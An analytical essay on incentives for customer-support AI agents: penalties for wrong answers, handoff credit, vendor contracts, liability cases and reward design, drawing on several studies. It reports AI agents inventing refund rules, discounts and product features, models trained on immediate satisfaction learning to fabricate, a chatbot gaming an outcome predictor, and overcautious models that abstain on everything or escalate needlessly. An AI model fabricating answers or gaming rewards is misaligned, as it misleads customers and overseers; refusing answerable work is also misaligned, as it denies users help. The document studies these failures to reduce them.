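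Companies can also tell an agent to assume that customers are impatient. Pu and colleagues tested the effect by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked 124 questions, compared with 186 under the original prompt. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points, down from 23.3.

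## Metrics that put a price on a wrong answer

Telling an agent that the user is very busy gives it a reason to ask fewer questions. A company can similarly penalize wrong answers in the agent's training, its prompt, the tests the company uses to decide which agent to buy, or the vendor's contract.

Suppose the company can tell right answers from wrong ones. It gives 1 point for a right answer, h points for a handoff, and deducts w points for a wrong answer. Answering then scores better than a handoff when

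p > (h + w)/(1 + w)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer and no credit for handoffs give a confidence threshold of 0.9, as on Kalai and colleagues' exam. A handoff credit of 0.9 with no penalty gives the same threshold, as does a credit of 0.5 with a penalty of 4. All three schemes rank agents identically on the same conversations. The choice matters when vendors are paid by the point, because a vendor that earned 0.9 per handoff could transfer every customer and still collect 90% of the maximum payment.

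### A deployed example from Cursor

Cursor, whose coding agent Composer learned to ask too many questions, has used a penalty for wrong answers in another product. Its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion the programmer can accept with a keypress. Often the code doesn't indicate what the programmer will do next, and in those cases it is best not to make a suggestion.

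Cursor could have trained a separate model to block weak suggestions, as GitHub Copilot apparently did in 2022 with a filter that hid anything scoring below 15%. It chose to train Tab itself to hold back. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a target of 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

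0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. The reward Cursor really uses is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. But the recipe works for any threshold t, with 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Other differences between the two models may explain part of the gain.

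Tab's reward depends on acceptance, which is a decent stand-in for quality when a programmer can read the suggestion and see that it is wrong, but support customers often can't tell. In the earlier example, 90% of customers left satisfied after a right answer and 60% after a wrong one. With Tab's 25% target, an agent would send every draft, even one that was certain to be false. The company could raise the target to 87%, the acceptance rate for drafts that are 90% likely to be right, but that works only if it knows how often customers accept wrong answers. If they accept 80% of them instead of 60%, the agent would send any draft with more than a 70% chance of being right. If they accept 87%, it would again send every draft.

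### Do models obey a price in the prompt?

Training is expensive, so a company may prefer to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the agent's instructions. But the 11 models in *Honesty over Accuracy*, which ranged from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost never abstained on school maths problems, even at a penalty of 100 points. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, although the models got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 6% wrong scores about −5 points per question, while one that always says "I don't know" would score zero.

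The penalty changed the models' behaviour more on graduate-level science questions, which were much harder for them. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of these when the prompt stated no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty was 100. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. But a model can fail even when it notices the penalty. On one maths problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", then gave a wrong number anyway.

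The paper proposes putting the penalty into training. A model gets no credit for "I don't know" and loses λ points for a wrong answer, so it should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard competition maths with different values of λ. The last column of the table counts each "I don't know" as a $6 handoff and each wrong answer as a $60 mistake.

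| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | $6.87 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | $4.12 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | $4.12 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | $3.92 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | $3.71 |

At these prices, the copy trained without a penalty costs more than sending every problem to an operator. The cheapest copy was trained with a penalty of 10, close to the 9 implied by a $60 mistake and a $6 handoff. Even a penalty of 1 achieves most of the saving.

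An "I don't know" can also go to a less cautious copy instead of a person. When the researchers tried the copies in order, from the most cautious (a penalty of 10) to the least (a penalty of 1), 88.5% of the final answers were right and 6.9% were wrong. This would save operators a lot of work, but it would cost $4.39 per problem, which is more than having the most cautious copy hand off directly to a person.

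Stating the penalty in the prompt still had only a weak effect after training. The researchers trained another model on all the penalties at once and stated the current one in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. That is awkward for customer service, where the same agent may need to be 25% sure before giving an opening time and 99% sure before giving a fare rule.

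### Stating the costs and the odds

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt has more effect if the model also has an estimate of how reliable its answer is and decides separately whether to act on that answer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on predicting real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking. Each case came with a hint, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, was shown that prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

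The researchers varied the accuracy of the hints to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. When the prompt included no costs, this threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, one of them Llama 3.3 70B. A threshold over 100% means the model would probably escalate most cases even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. For example, GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

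A threshold of 53% makes sense if a mistake costs about twice as much as a handoff, and one of 91% makes sense if it costs 11 times as much. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could therefore change the cost it assigns to a mistake, relative to a handoff, fivefold without anyone deciding to.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints, the models' escalation rates implied overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Such errors also shift the threshold at which an agent answers. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by ten points and aims to answer only when that chance is at least 90%, it will answer when the actual chance is as low as 80%.

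The researchers then told two models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its decision is less than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by that standard.

| Set-up | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Costs stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
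| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

For Qwen, neither reasoning nor penalties had much effect alone, apparently because the model needed to reason about the penalties to make use of them.

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen on examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. Its decisions became close to perfect, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

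Without the hints, correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model, which had been trained to weigh the cost of errors, still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, the exact figure mattered, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

A real support agent is usually in that position. Nobody can tell it how likely its draft about sale boots is to be right. The company could calculate accuracy by topic from conversations that staff have checked, but an average can hide the questions the agent usually gets wrong. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time on ordinary returns questions but 10% of the time on those about sale items, which make up one in twenty returns questions. Its average for returns is about 95%, which is above the 90% threshold,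 so it answers the sale questions too, at an expected cost of $54 each.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also assume fixed, known costs and a choice between two predictions, whereas a support agent can write almost anything. Their results are good evidence that a model can apply these costs correctly, but a company still has to supply the odds.

### Giving credit for a correct transfer

A test can reward honesty without estimating probabilities if the person or model grading the conversation decides whether a transfer was the right outcome. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Dialpad, which uses AI agents for customer support. The researchers extracted common procedures from about 350,000 real transcripts and built 500 simulated conversations around them, about billing, refunds, appointments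 and similar matters.

A judging model puts each conversation into one of five categories:

- success
- partial success
- failure
- appropriately transferred, if the agent was right to pass the customer to a person
- appropriately out of scope, if there was no way to solve the problem and the agent correctly said so

Full success and the two "appropriate" outcomes can all count as a pass. The agent must also follow the company's procedure and rules, and it fails if it claims an action it never carried out, such as cancelling an order. The judge is not allowed to penalise an agent for lacking a fact that was in neither its instructions nor its tool results.

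Under these rules, an honest handoff about the sale boots passes, whereas it would score zero on Ada's resolution rate. The word "appropriately" also removes the reward for transferring everyone, because a needless transfer should fail when the policy is in the documents. If the policy isn't there, a transfer passes and a guess should fail.

Whether an invented answer fails depends on the judge. The rule about false claims covers actions, so an invented refund period fails only if the judge detects that it breaks the company's procedure. Laskar and colleagues had five models judge the same conversations, and on average two judges agreed on 84.2% of verdicts. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since most conversations failed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the average was 0.524. GPT-5.4, the best agent, passed 33.8% of conversations according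 to the strictest judge and 58.6% according to the most lenient. There were no human verdicts to check the judges against.

The study also reports passes as a single figure, so an agent that solves problems can score the same as one that transfers them well. A company using these categories would do better to show each one separately on its dashboard.

### Terms a contract could include

Three contract changes would give a vendor paid per resolution less reason to let its agent guess. Two of them already exist in limited form.

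| Term | Already in use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a reopened case | Intercom deducts its fee if the customer returns to the same conversation | A refund if the customer returns by phone, email or new chat within a set time |
| Payment for a handoff | Intercom charges $0.99 for a handoff that the client wrote into a Procedure | Payment for any handoff that a reviewer judges correct |
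| Penalty for an audited error | – | A charge to the vendor for each false answer found in a sample |

Some private contracts, such as those Sierra negotiates with each client, may already contain the terms in the last column. Lawyers have so far tended to suggest other controls. *AI Gone Wild*, a commentary on *Moffatt* by the law firm Manatt, advises companies to agree with vendors on what a chatbot may tell customers, and to have a procedure for when its statements contradict official policy. These controls limit what the agent talks about but don't change what the vendor earns from a mistake.

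A refund can only reduce what the vendor earns from a false answer to zero, so a penalty is still needed. That penalty has to be large if the client audits only a small sample of conversations. Suppose the vendor earns $0.99 whenever a customer leaves after an answer and nothing for a handoff. A draft that is 90% likely to be right earns $0.86 on average, and 6% of such drafts leave the customer believing something false. Sending the draft and handing off are worth the same to the vendor only if each of those false answers costs it about $14. If the client checks only 2% of conversations, the penalty for each error it finds has to be about $718.

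Paying $0.50 for each correct handoff reduces that penalty to about $301. A reviewer should decide which handoffs earn the payment, because a flat fee for every handoff would reward the vendor for passing on questions its agent could have answered. Vendors would reasonably object to a $301 charge for an error that came from the client's outdated help page, so the contract would need to distinguish fabrications from honest errors.

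### Courts and angry customers

Courts can also hold companies liable for false answers from their AI. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The overviews had associated two publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the AI had confused them with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made the connection. Google argued that users could check the results themselves. The court rejected this argument, much as the Canadian tribunal had in *Moffatt*.

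Search engines normally have some legal protection when they link to other people's pages. The Munich court denied Google that protection because it regarded the overview as Google's own content. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary. The ruling may not last, since it is an interim injunction from a lower court. TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reported in June that Google would challenge the ruling and that the company considered the case a matter of isolated errors.

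The ruling puts a lower price on a false answer than its fine of up to €250,000 per violation suggests, because the fine applies only if Google breaks the order by repeating those claims. For the original errors, Google had to pay 80% of the costs of the case. The publishers also knew that the claims were false and had a strong reason to sue, unlike a customer who believes an invented refund rule.

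Other cases are also biased towards errors that somebody notices. Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* mentions a suit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company. An AI Overview had falsely named the company as the defendant in a lawsuit, and a customer cancelled a contract. In Britain, according to a February 2026 Reddit post cited in JOST's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a shop's chat assistant made up an 80% discount and the customer ordered more than £8,000 of goods. The post is one person's request for legal advice, not a ruling, but it shows that a made-up offer can be expensive if the customer acts on it at once.

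In April 2025, Cursor's AI support bot told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). eChai Ventures' *Customer support*, a short guide for company founders, adds that the false policy led customers to cancel publicly. If so, Cursor lost business over the error without a court being involved. Customers had a reason to object because the invented rule was bad for them. If the bot had invented a rule in their favour, such as a longer refund period, they would have been pleased until they tried to use it.

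### Does the cost reach the dashboard?

When a company pays compensation for its agent's wrong answer, the people who tune the agent may not bear the cost. The legal department may pay the claim while the support team's resolution rate still counts the conversation that caused it as resolved.

Complaints can also take an indirect route, even when they come from lawyers rather than ordinary customers. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google with a formal demand on 2 February 2026 and also sent an email. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had still produced a similar overview. By the time of the judgment, the text had changed and included a warning not to confuse the companies, but the judgment doesn't establish whether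 the complaint led to the change.

Even charging every payout to the support team might not change the team's behaviour much. Suppose a false fare rule leads to $650 in compensation, about as many dollars as Air Canada had to pay in damages, but only one misled customer in 100 makes a claim. The expected payout is then $6.50 per false answer. If a handoff costs $6 and the team counts only these two costs, it would have the agent answer whenever the answer was at least about 8% likely to be right. The other 99 customers bear their own losses, which never appear in the company's accounts.

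Liability therefore supports premise 4, that later costs have too little effect or come too late, more than it undermines it. Liability could discourage made-up answers more if companies recorded each refund, complaint and legal cost against the conversation that caused it, and then removed that conversation from the resolution rate. Insurance could also help. Andrews reports that insurers are still working out how to cover AI incidents, and that companies which manage the risk early may influence insurers' attitude. If premiums depended on audited error rates, companies would pay for false answers that no customer had noticed.

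### Rough estimates and excessive caution

Nobody knows exactly what a wrong answer costs. Some mistakes cost nothing and others lose a customer for years. But a rough estimate is still useful. If a company assumes that a mistake costs $60, it might set the threshold at 90%. If the true cost is $30, the threshold should be 80%, and the company wastes up to $3 on each draft between the two thresholds by handing off a question the agent could have answered. If the true cost is $120, the threshold should be 95%, and the company wastes up to $6 on each draft in between. A containment score lets the agent send a draft with a 10% chance of being right, which wastes $48 even if a mistake costs only the assumed $60.

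The maths experiment supports this. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 led to average costs within 20 cents of one another.

Using the same penalty for wrong answers on every topic would be a worse mistake than setting a rough penalty for each. The weak response to penalties in the prompt suggests that a company shouldn't rely on the model to adjust to them. Ordinary software could apply separate thresholds to questions about opening times, refunds and fares, if it had a reliable estimate of the agent's accuracy on each question.

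Excessive caution is a more serious danger, because *Honesty over Accuracy* found it in practice. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that answered nothing. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training before falling to about 10%. A model that is still bad at the task probably loses so many points by answering that it stops, and then never improves. Starting with a lower penalty might avoid this.

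On the competition maths, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about six wrong answers for each right answer lost, though a small part of that came from better formatting. Raising it from 0 to 10 lost almost three right answers for each wrong one removed. That extra caution is worthwhile if a mistake costs $60 and a handoff costs $6. But if operators are also wrong one time in twenty, a handoff effectively costs $9, and the copy trained with a penalty of 10 costs $4.75 per problem, more than the $4.30 for the copy trained with a penalty of 5.

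High enough legal liability could have the same effect on a whole company. Techdirt suggests that Google might remove AI Overviews in Germany if a higher court upholds the ruling, and quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that liability could make many current uses of agents unprofitable. That may be the correct result for services that cannot be right often enough to make up for the harm they do. But if a shoe shop stopped using its agent, all its customers would wait longer, including those whose questions the agent would have answered correctly.

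Assigning costs to both mistakes and escalations can also make an agent less cautious. Llama 3.3 70B escalated too often before it was told of any costs, and penalizing only mistakes would give it no reason to escalate less. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju included cases in their fine-tuning where a mistake cost only twice as much as escalating, so the model also learned when to proceed without escalating. A support agent likewise needs training that penalizes wrong answers and counts the operator's time as a cost when the agent hands off a question its documents answer.

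## Checking claims and waiting for the outcome

A company can penalise a wrong answer only if somebody finds it. Customers who leave without commenting tell the company little, and those who rate the chat usually do so before acting on the answer. The company can learn more by checking each claim against evidence when the agent makes it, or by waiting to see whether the customer's problem was solved.

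### Scoring one claim at a time

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (November 2026) gives the fullest public account of claim checking in customer service. It describes how T-Tech built and tested an agent that answers questions about a bank's referral bonuses.

Operators can open records that the agent can't, which causes a problem if the agent is trained in the obvious way, by copying their past replies. T-Tech used a checking agent called Walker to split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims. Walker found full support for only 74.8% of them in the agent's documents and customer data. An agent that copied the remaining claims would be making them up, even where the operator had been right.

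The unsupported claims also exposed gaps in the documents. For example, operators had been telling customers that their status would update within 96 hours, but Walker could not find that rule in any of the documents, so an editor added it. Each such addition gives the agent one fewer question to guess at or hand off, which no change to the scoring can do. Editors had to check Walker's reports before adding anything, because about a third of the gaps it flagged in a test were false alarms.

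T-Tech then trained an open-weights model, Qwen3.6-27B, with reinforcement learning on 4,270 past conversations. The model wrote eight replies to each. The reward for a reply was

R = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × w_rule × w_traj

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| p | How well the evidence the agent looked up supports its factual claims, from 0 to 1 | Multiplies everything the reply earns for content |
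| c | How many of the operator's supported claims the reply includes, with a cap if it misses what the customer wanted | Raises the content score from 0.3p to p |
| q | Share of the relevant document sections the agent read | Adds up to 0.2, and less when p is low |
| w_rule | Broken support rules and failure to address the customer's need | Multiplies the total by 1 at best and 0.4 at worst |
| w_traj | Overlong or malformed output | Halves the total for each fault, with a further cut for length |

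Suppose an operator told a customer three things that the documents support. Leaving aside q and the two penalties, an agent that repeats two of them and adds nothing scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or 0.77. If it also invents a refund rule, a third of its claims are unsupported and the score falls to 0.51. An entirely invented reply scores zero, even if the customer would have believed it.

The reward treats honest replies unevenly. If nobody could answer the question from the evidence and the agent admits this, T-Tech sets c to at least 0.5, so the admission earns about 0.65 if its few claims are all supported. A reply that only asks a clarifying question has p capped at 0.6, and earns about 0.18 if the operator had answered directly with supported facts. A handoff earns nothing unless the customer seems to have asked for a person, or the case needed neither documents nor customer records. The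 formula therefore has the same fault as containment when it scores handoffs, because an agent that opens the records, finds no answer and hands off scores no better than one that invents everything, and worse than one whose answer is half supported.

### What the different rewards produced

T-Tech tried several rewards and tested the resulting models on 500 conversations that its old bot had passed to operators. One judging model flagged answers that contained unsupported claims, distorted the evidence or broke a support rule. Another checked whether each answer addressed what the customer wanted.

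| Reward | Answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of supported operator claims (c) only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Precision (p) only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Both, with equal weight | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| The same, with a bonus for reading and a penalty for broken rules | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| The same, with precision as a multiplier | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
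| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding coverage alone encourages an agent to include what an operator would have mentioned, but does not penalise it for adding made-up details. Precision alone favours short, safe replies that leave parts of the question unanswered. The final reward did better than precision alone on both measures, but its replies addressed the customer's need much less often than replies under coverage alone. That comparison overstates the advantage of coverage, because the judge of customers' needs did not check facts and could count a false answer as fully addressing a need.

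Much of the late improvement came from replacing a general score for rule-following with ten specific checks. T-Tech wrote 14 candidate checks based on experts' comments on 674 answers. One was whether the agent had confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. T-Tech kept a check only if the agent failed it in more than 5% of conversations and clearly more often than operators did.

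For comparison, T-Tech also trained a version of the same model to imitate conversations written by GPT-5.5. The judge flagged 13.6% of this comparison model's answers, but the model answered only 60.2% of the time. Per 100 conversations, it gave 8.2 flagged answers and the final agent gave 7.6, a much smaller gap than the one between their percentages of flagged answers. The two differed more in fabrication, with the judge finding unsupported outside facts in 6.0% of the comparison model's answers and 0.8% of the final agent's, or 3.6 and 0.7 per 100 conversations.

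Most of the final agent's remaining errors distorted a real source. T-Tech gives a hypothetical example in which the agent reads that a status updates within 96 hours and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. Checking claims against documents catches an error like this only if the judge reads both sentences carefully.

### Containment and errors on live customers

T-Tech then tested several agents with real customers for nine days, with about 3,800 customers per agent. Experts reviewed 800 conversations from each of the three models T-Tech had trained, without knowing which agent was in each conversation.

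| Agent | Containment | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule-based bot | 63.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | – |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Rewarded for resembling operators' answers | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Final agent | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The final agent's containment was only 2.2 points higher than the imitator's, although the imitator made critical errors more than three times as often. The experts also found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the imitator's answers and 0.6% of the final agent's. A manager choosing among the three trained agents by containment alone would have picked the final agent, but would have picked the imitator if its containment had been three points higher.

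The trial also suggests that an agent can be more accurate without containing fewer conversations. Of the three agents T-Tech had trained, the most careful one contained the most conversations, and it came within a point of GPT-5.5. The trial does not show that agents can hand off honestly without lowering containment, because the final agent did well by answering more questions from evidence and its training had given it little reason to hand off.

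The agent that resembled operators suggests that offline tests of helpfulness can be misleading. A judging model, using templates based on operators' replies, rated its answers above the final agent's in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. But with real customers, it had the lowest containment of the three trained agents.

In a further eight-day test, T-Tech compared the final agent with the old bot on about 17,600 conversations each. Containment rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. If the final agent had contained conversations merely by getting rid of people, repeat contact should have risen. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the final agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's.

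Satisfaction ratings did not reflect this improvement. The average fell from 4.45 to 4.38 out of 5, a difference small enough to be chance, and only about one in ten conversations got a rating. A company that relied on CSAT would have had no reason to replace a bot that made errors almost three times as often as its replacement.

These results come from one company, one language and one narrow subject, and the agent could only look things up, not issue refunds or change accounts. The eight-day period was also short, although containment stayed between 84% and 88% over four later weeks of monitoring. The new agent differed from the old bot in its documents, tools and model, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the reward.

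A claim can also be false even when the agent's evidence supports it, so an agent that repeats an outdated help page can get a perfect precision score. T-Tech's experts could see live customer records, so they could catch some errors that checking claims against the agent's own evidence would miss.

Airbnb uses similar checks to decide whether it can release a system. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists fixed conditions for its support assistant, including at least 90% on correctness, at least 75% on support from evidence, and no more than 1% bad responses. Better results with live customers, such as higher containment, can't make up for failing a condition such as correctness. Airbnb tests each judging model against experts' labels before relying on it.

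Airbnb also found that actions are easier to check than sentences. In 2.14% of sampled turns, its old system referred to cancellation or refund options that didn't exist. The new system must pick each option from a list by its identifier, and the software blocks anything else, which cut the figure to zero. This method can't check everything an agent might write about sale boots, because no list can cover every possible sentence.

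### Asking the customer again after the outcome

Some claims can't be checked against a document, but the customer eventually learns whether they were true. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use that later knowledge to change the preference labels that train a model.

A customer who rates shopping advice straight after a chat is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Suppose a shop's data doesn't show whether a cheap television can play 3D films, and that 30% of such televisions can. A suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot claims that the television plays 3D films, a trusting customer expects a score near 1 from buying it, but the true average is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The immediate rating reflects that expectation, so the chatbot can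 get a better rating by raising the customer's hopes.

Liang and colleagues' method puts the outcome before the rating:

1. A language model plays a customer with one firm requirement, such as 3D films, and consults the chatbots of two shops.
2. The simulated customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer chooses the shop that gave better service, and that choice becomes the training label.

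Ordinary training leaves out the third step. When that step is included, a false claim that wins a sale leads to a disappointed customer and a worse label. The chatbot can't use persuasion to avoid the worse label, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it claimed.

The researchers then tested models trained in both ways on 200 people, who had to choose products from a simulated shop:

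| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who wanted to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots would have received equal ratings in a survey at the end of the chat, but their second ratings differed by more than a point.

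In one test conversation, the model trained on immediate feedback told a customer that all three televisions played 3D films and recommended the cheapest, at $953, although the data for that set didn't mention 3D. The model trained with hindsight said that 3D support was "not specified" for that set, but it could still recommend a $1,475 one that had it.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), counted such cases. When a chatbot had no information about the feature a customer wanted, training on immediate satisfaction raised the share of replies claiming the product had that feature from 20.9% to 84.5%. Replies that admitted not knowing fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The model's probability estimates suggest that it had become less likely to report the facts, not more confused about them.

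This is the most direct experimental support for premise 3, because the satisfaction signal produced the fabrications. But both models were small and are now old, the feedback came from a language model playing the customer, and the researchers tested the cheapest product, where the incentive to make a false claim was strongest. Real training with several rewards would probably have a weaker effect.

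Hindsight also misses some problems. In another test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The model trained with hindsight recommended one at $950 and didn't mention that a $770 model also had them. The customer learns only that the purchase meets the requirement, so the chatbot isn't penalized for the omission. People in the study who bought nothing got no new information. In customer service, someone who doesn't buy the boots because the agent honestly said "I can't confirm that" will never find out what they avoided.

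A support team could simulate outcomes for refunds in the same way, even without knowing the right rule. If the simulated returns desk rejects half of all claims on undocumented rules, an agent that promises refunds will disappoint half its customers, unlike an agent that admits doubt. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot model itself to simulate outcomes, the average value of customers' choices was 0.12. It was 0.18 with a much larger simulator and −0.71 with training on immediate feedback.

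They also show how much a company can miss by stopping too early. If γ is the weight of each day relative to the day before, and a day's result can vary by at most D, then judging two agents after N days can misstate the difference between them by up to

γ^(N+1) × D/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the error could be as large as 7.3D after two days, 2.1D after two weeks and 0.4D after a month. The actual error may be much smaller, but a label assigned on day two can't reflect a refund rule that only matters on day 30.

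### Combining early and late signals

Waiting for the outcome makes the signal more accurate but harder to learn from. A company may have to wait a week for a single outcome from a 20-message conversation, and that outcome won't show which message was at fault.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, met this problem with Ash, a mental health chatbot. They trained a model to make 39 predictions about users after each reply. Some concern the next one, two or five messages, such as whether the user will agree, complain or report an insight. Others concern whether the user will return within one, three or seven days. The score for a reply is a weighted sum,

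score = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + …

where each P is a predicted probability and each w is positive for behaviour the company wants and negative for behaviour it doesn't.

In simulated conversations, choosing replies only for their predicted effect on whether users would come back raised predicted retention by just 0.78 percentage points, because those predictions were nearly the same for every candidate reply. Using a mix of 26 predictions to choose replies raised it by 1.54 points. Choosing replies only for the user's agreement raised it by almost as much, 1.47 points, but the chatbot became sycophantic and users wrote shorter messages. In a live test with about 6,700 users in each group, a model trained on the mix raised the share of users who came back within a week by 2.6 points.

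A support team would have to reverse one of the signs, since it is a bad outcome when a customer contacts a shoe shop again about the same problem. The team would also need to choose its early signals carefully. Customers agree and say thanks quickly, but they also do so when they believe a false answer. Checking whether the documents support each claim is just as quick and doesn't depend on what the customer believes, so it would be a better signal to combine with a slow one such as repeat contact.

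Predicted outcomes are also easier to game than real ones. One of Zhu and colleagues' training methods produced a model that used "later" for 69.9% of the words it wrote. The outcome predictor still estimated a seven-point gain in retention, and the researchers found the fault by reading the conversations.

### What repeat contact misses

Repeat contact is the easiest real outcome for a support team to track, because the company already records who gets in touch. But it only catches mistakes that customers discover and report within the tracking period, through a channel the company can link to the original chat. A customer who gives up looks the same in the data as one whose problem was solved, and one who phones instead may be counted as a new case.

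The length of the window matters too. In T-Tech's test, the new agent's advantage over the old bot was 5.2 percentage points after 48 hours but 2.9 after five days. Some problems may have surfaced late, or some customers may have had new questions. Even five days would have missed Jake Moffatt, who applied for his refund on the sixth day. A sensible window depends on the claim, since customers discover a wrong opening time the next morning but a wrong refund period only when they try to return a purchase.

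Longer windows include more unrelated contacts, which makes it harder to tell which conversation caused a complaint. A customer may hear a false rule from the AI agent on Monday, get a vague answer from an operator on Wednesday and complain on Friday. Software that attributes complaints to the latest conversation would count the agent's mistake against the operator. An operator who handles the complaint could record where the false rule came from, but that takes time and the customer may not remember.

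Measuring repeat contact can penalise honesty. If an agent tells a customer it can't confirm the rule and asks them to check back tomorrow, the customer's return counts against it, while an agent that invents a rule may not see the customer again for weeks. To avoid this, the company would have to exclude follow-ups the agent had arranged, and then make sure agents didn't arrange follow-ups with every customer.

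### Experts and judging models make mistakes too

Expert audits find errors that customers never report, but they require large samples. In 800 reviews per agent, T-Tech found about 25 critical errors by the imitator and seven by the final agent. All three trained agents stayed under T-Tech's 5% limit for critical errors, so the audit was more useful for comparing agents than for approving them.

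Experts do not always agree on what an error is, so T-Tech has five people assess each conversation and counts an error only if at least three choose the same category. This filters out personal taste, but it also excludes real mistakes that fewer than three of them notice.

Raw agreement between reviewers can look better than it is. Gupta and colleagues describe how Nubank requires a minimum level of agreement among people before it trusts a judging model on the same task. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, removes agreement due to chance:

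κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10% of answers and agree on 90% of all answers. They would agree on 82% by chance, so κ is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Nubank's researchers give κ values above 0.8 as an example of high agreement.

Agreement between T-Tech's main judging model and its human reviewers was κ = 0.38 on 1,025 answers. The model missed 103 substantive errors, and the reviewers wrongly flagged 139 answers because their screens garbled currency symbols that customers had seen correctly. T-Tech found this only by going through the disagreements by hand.

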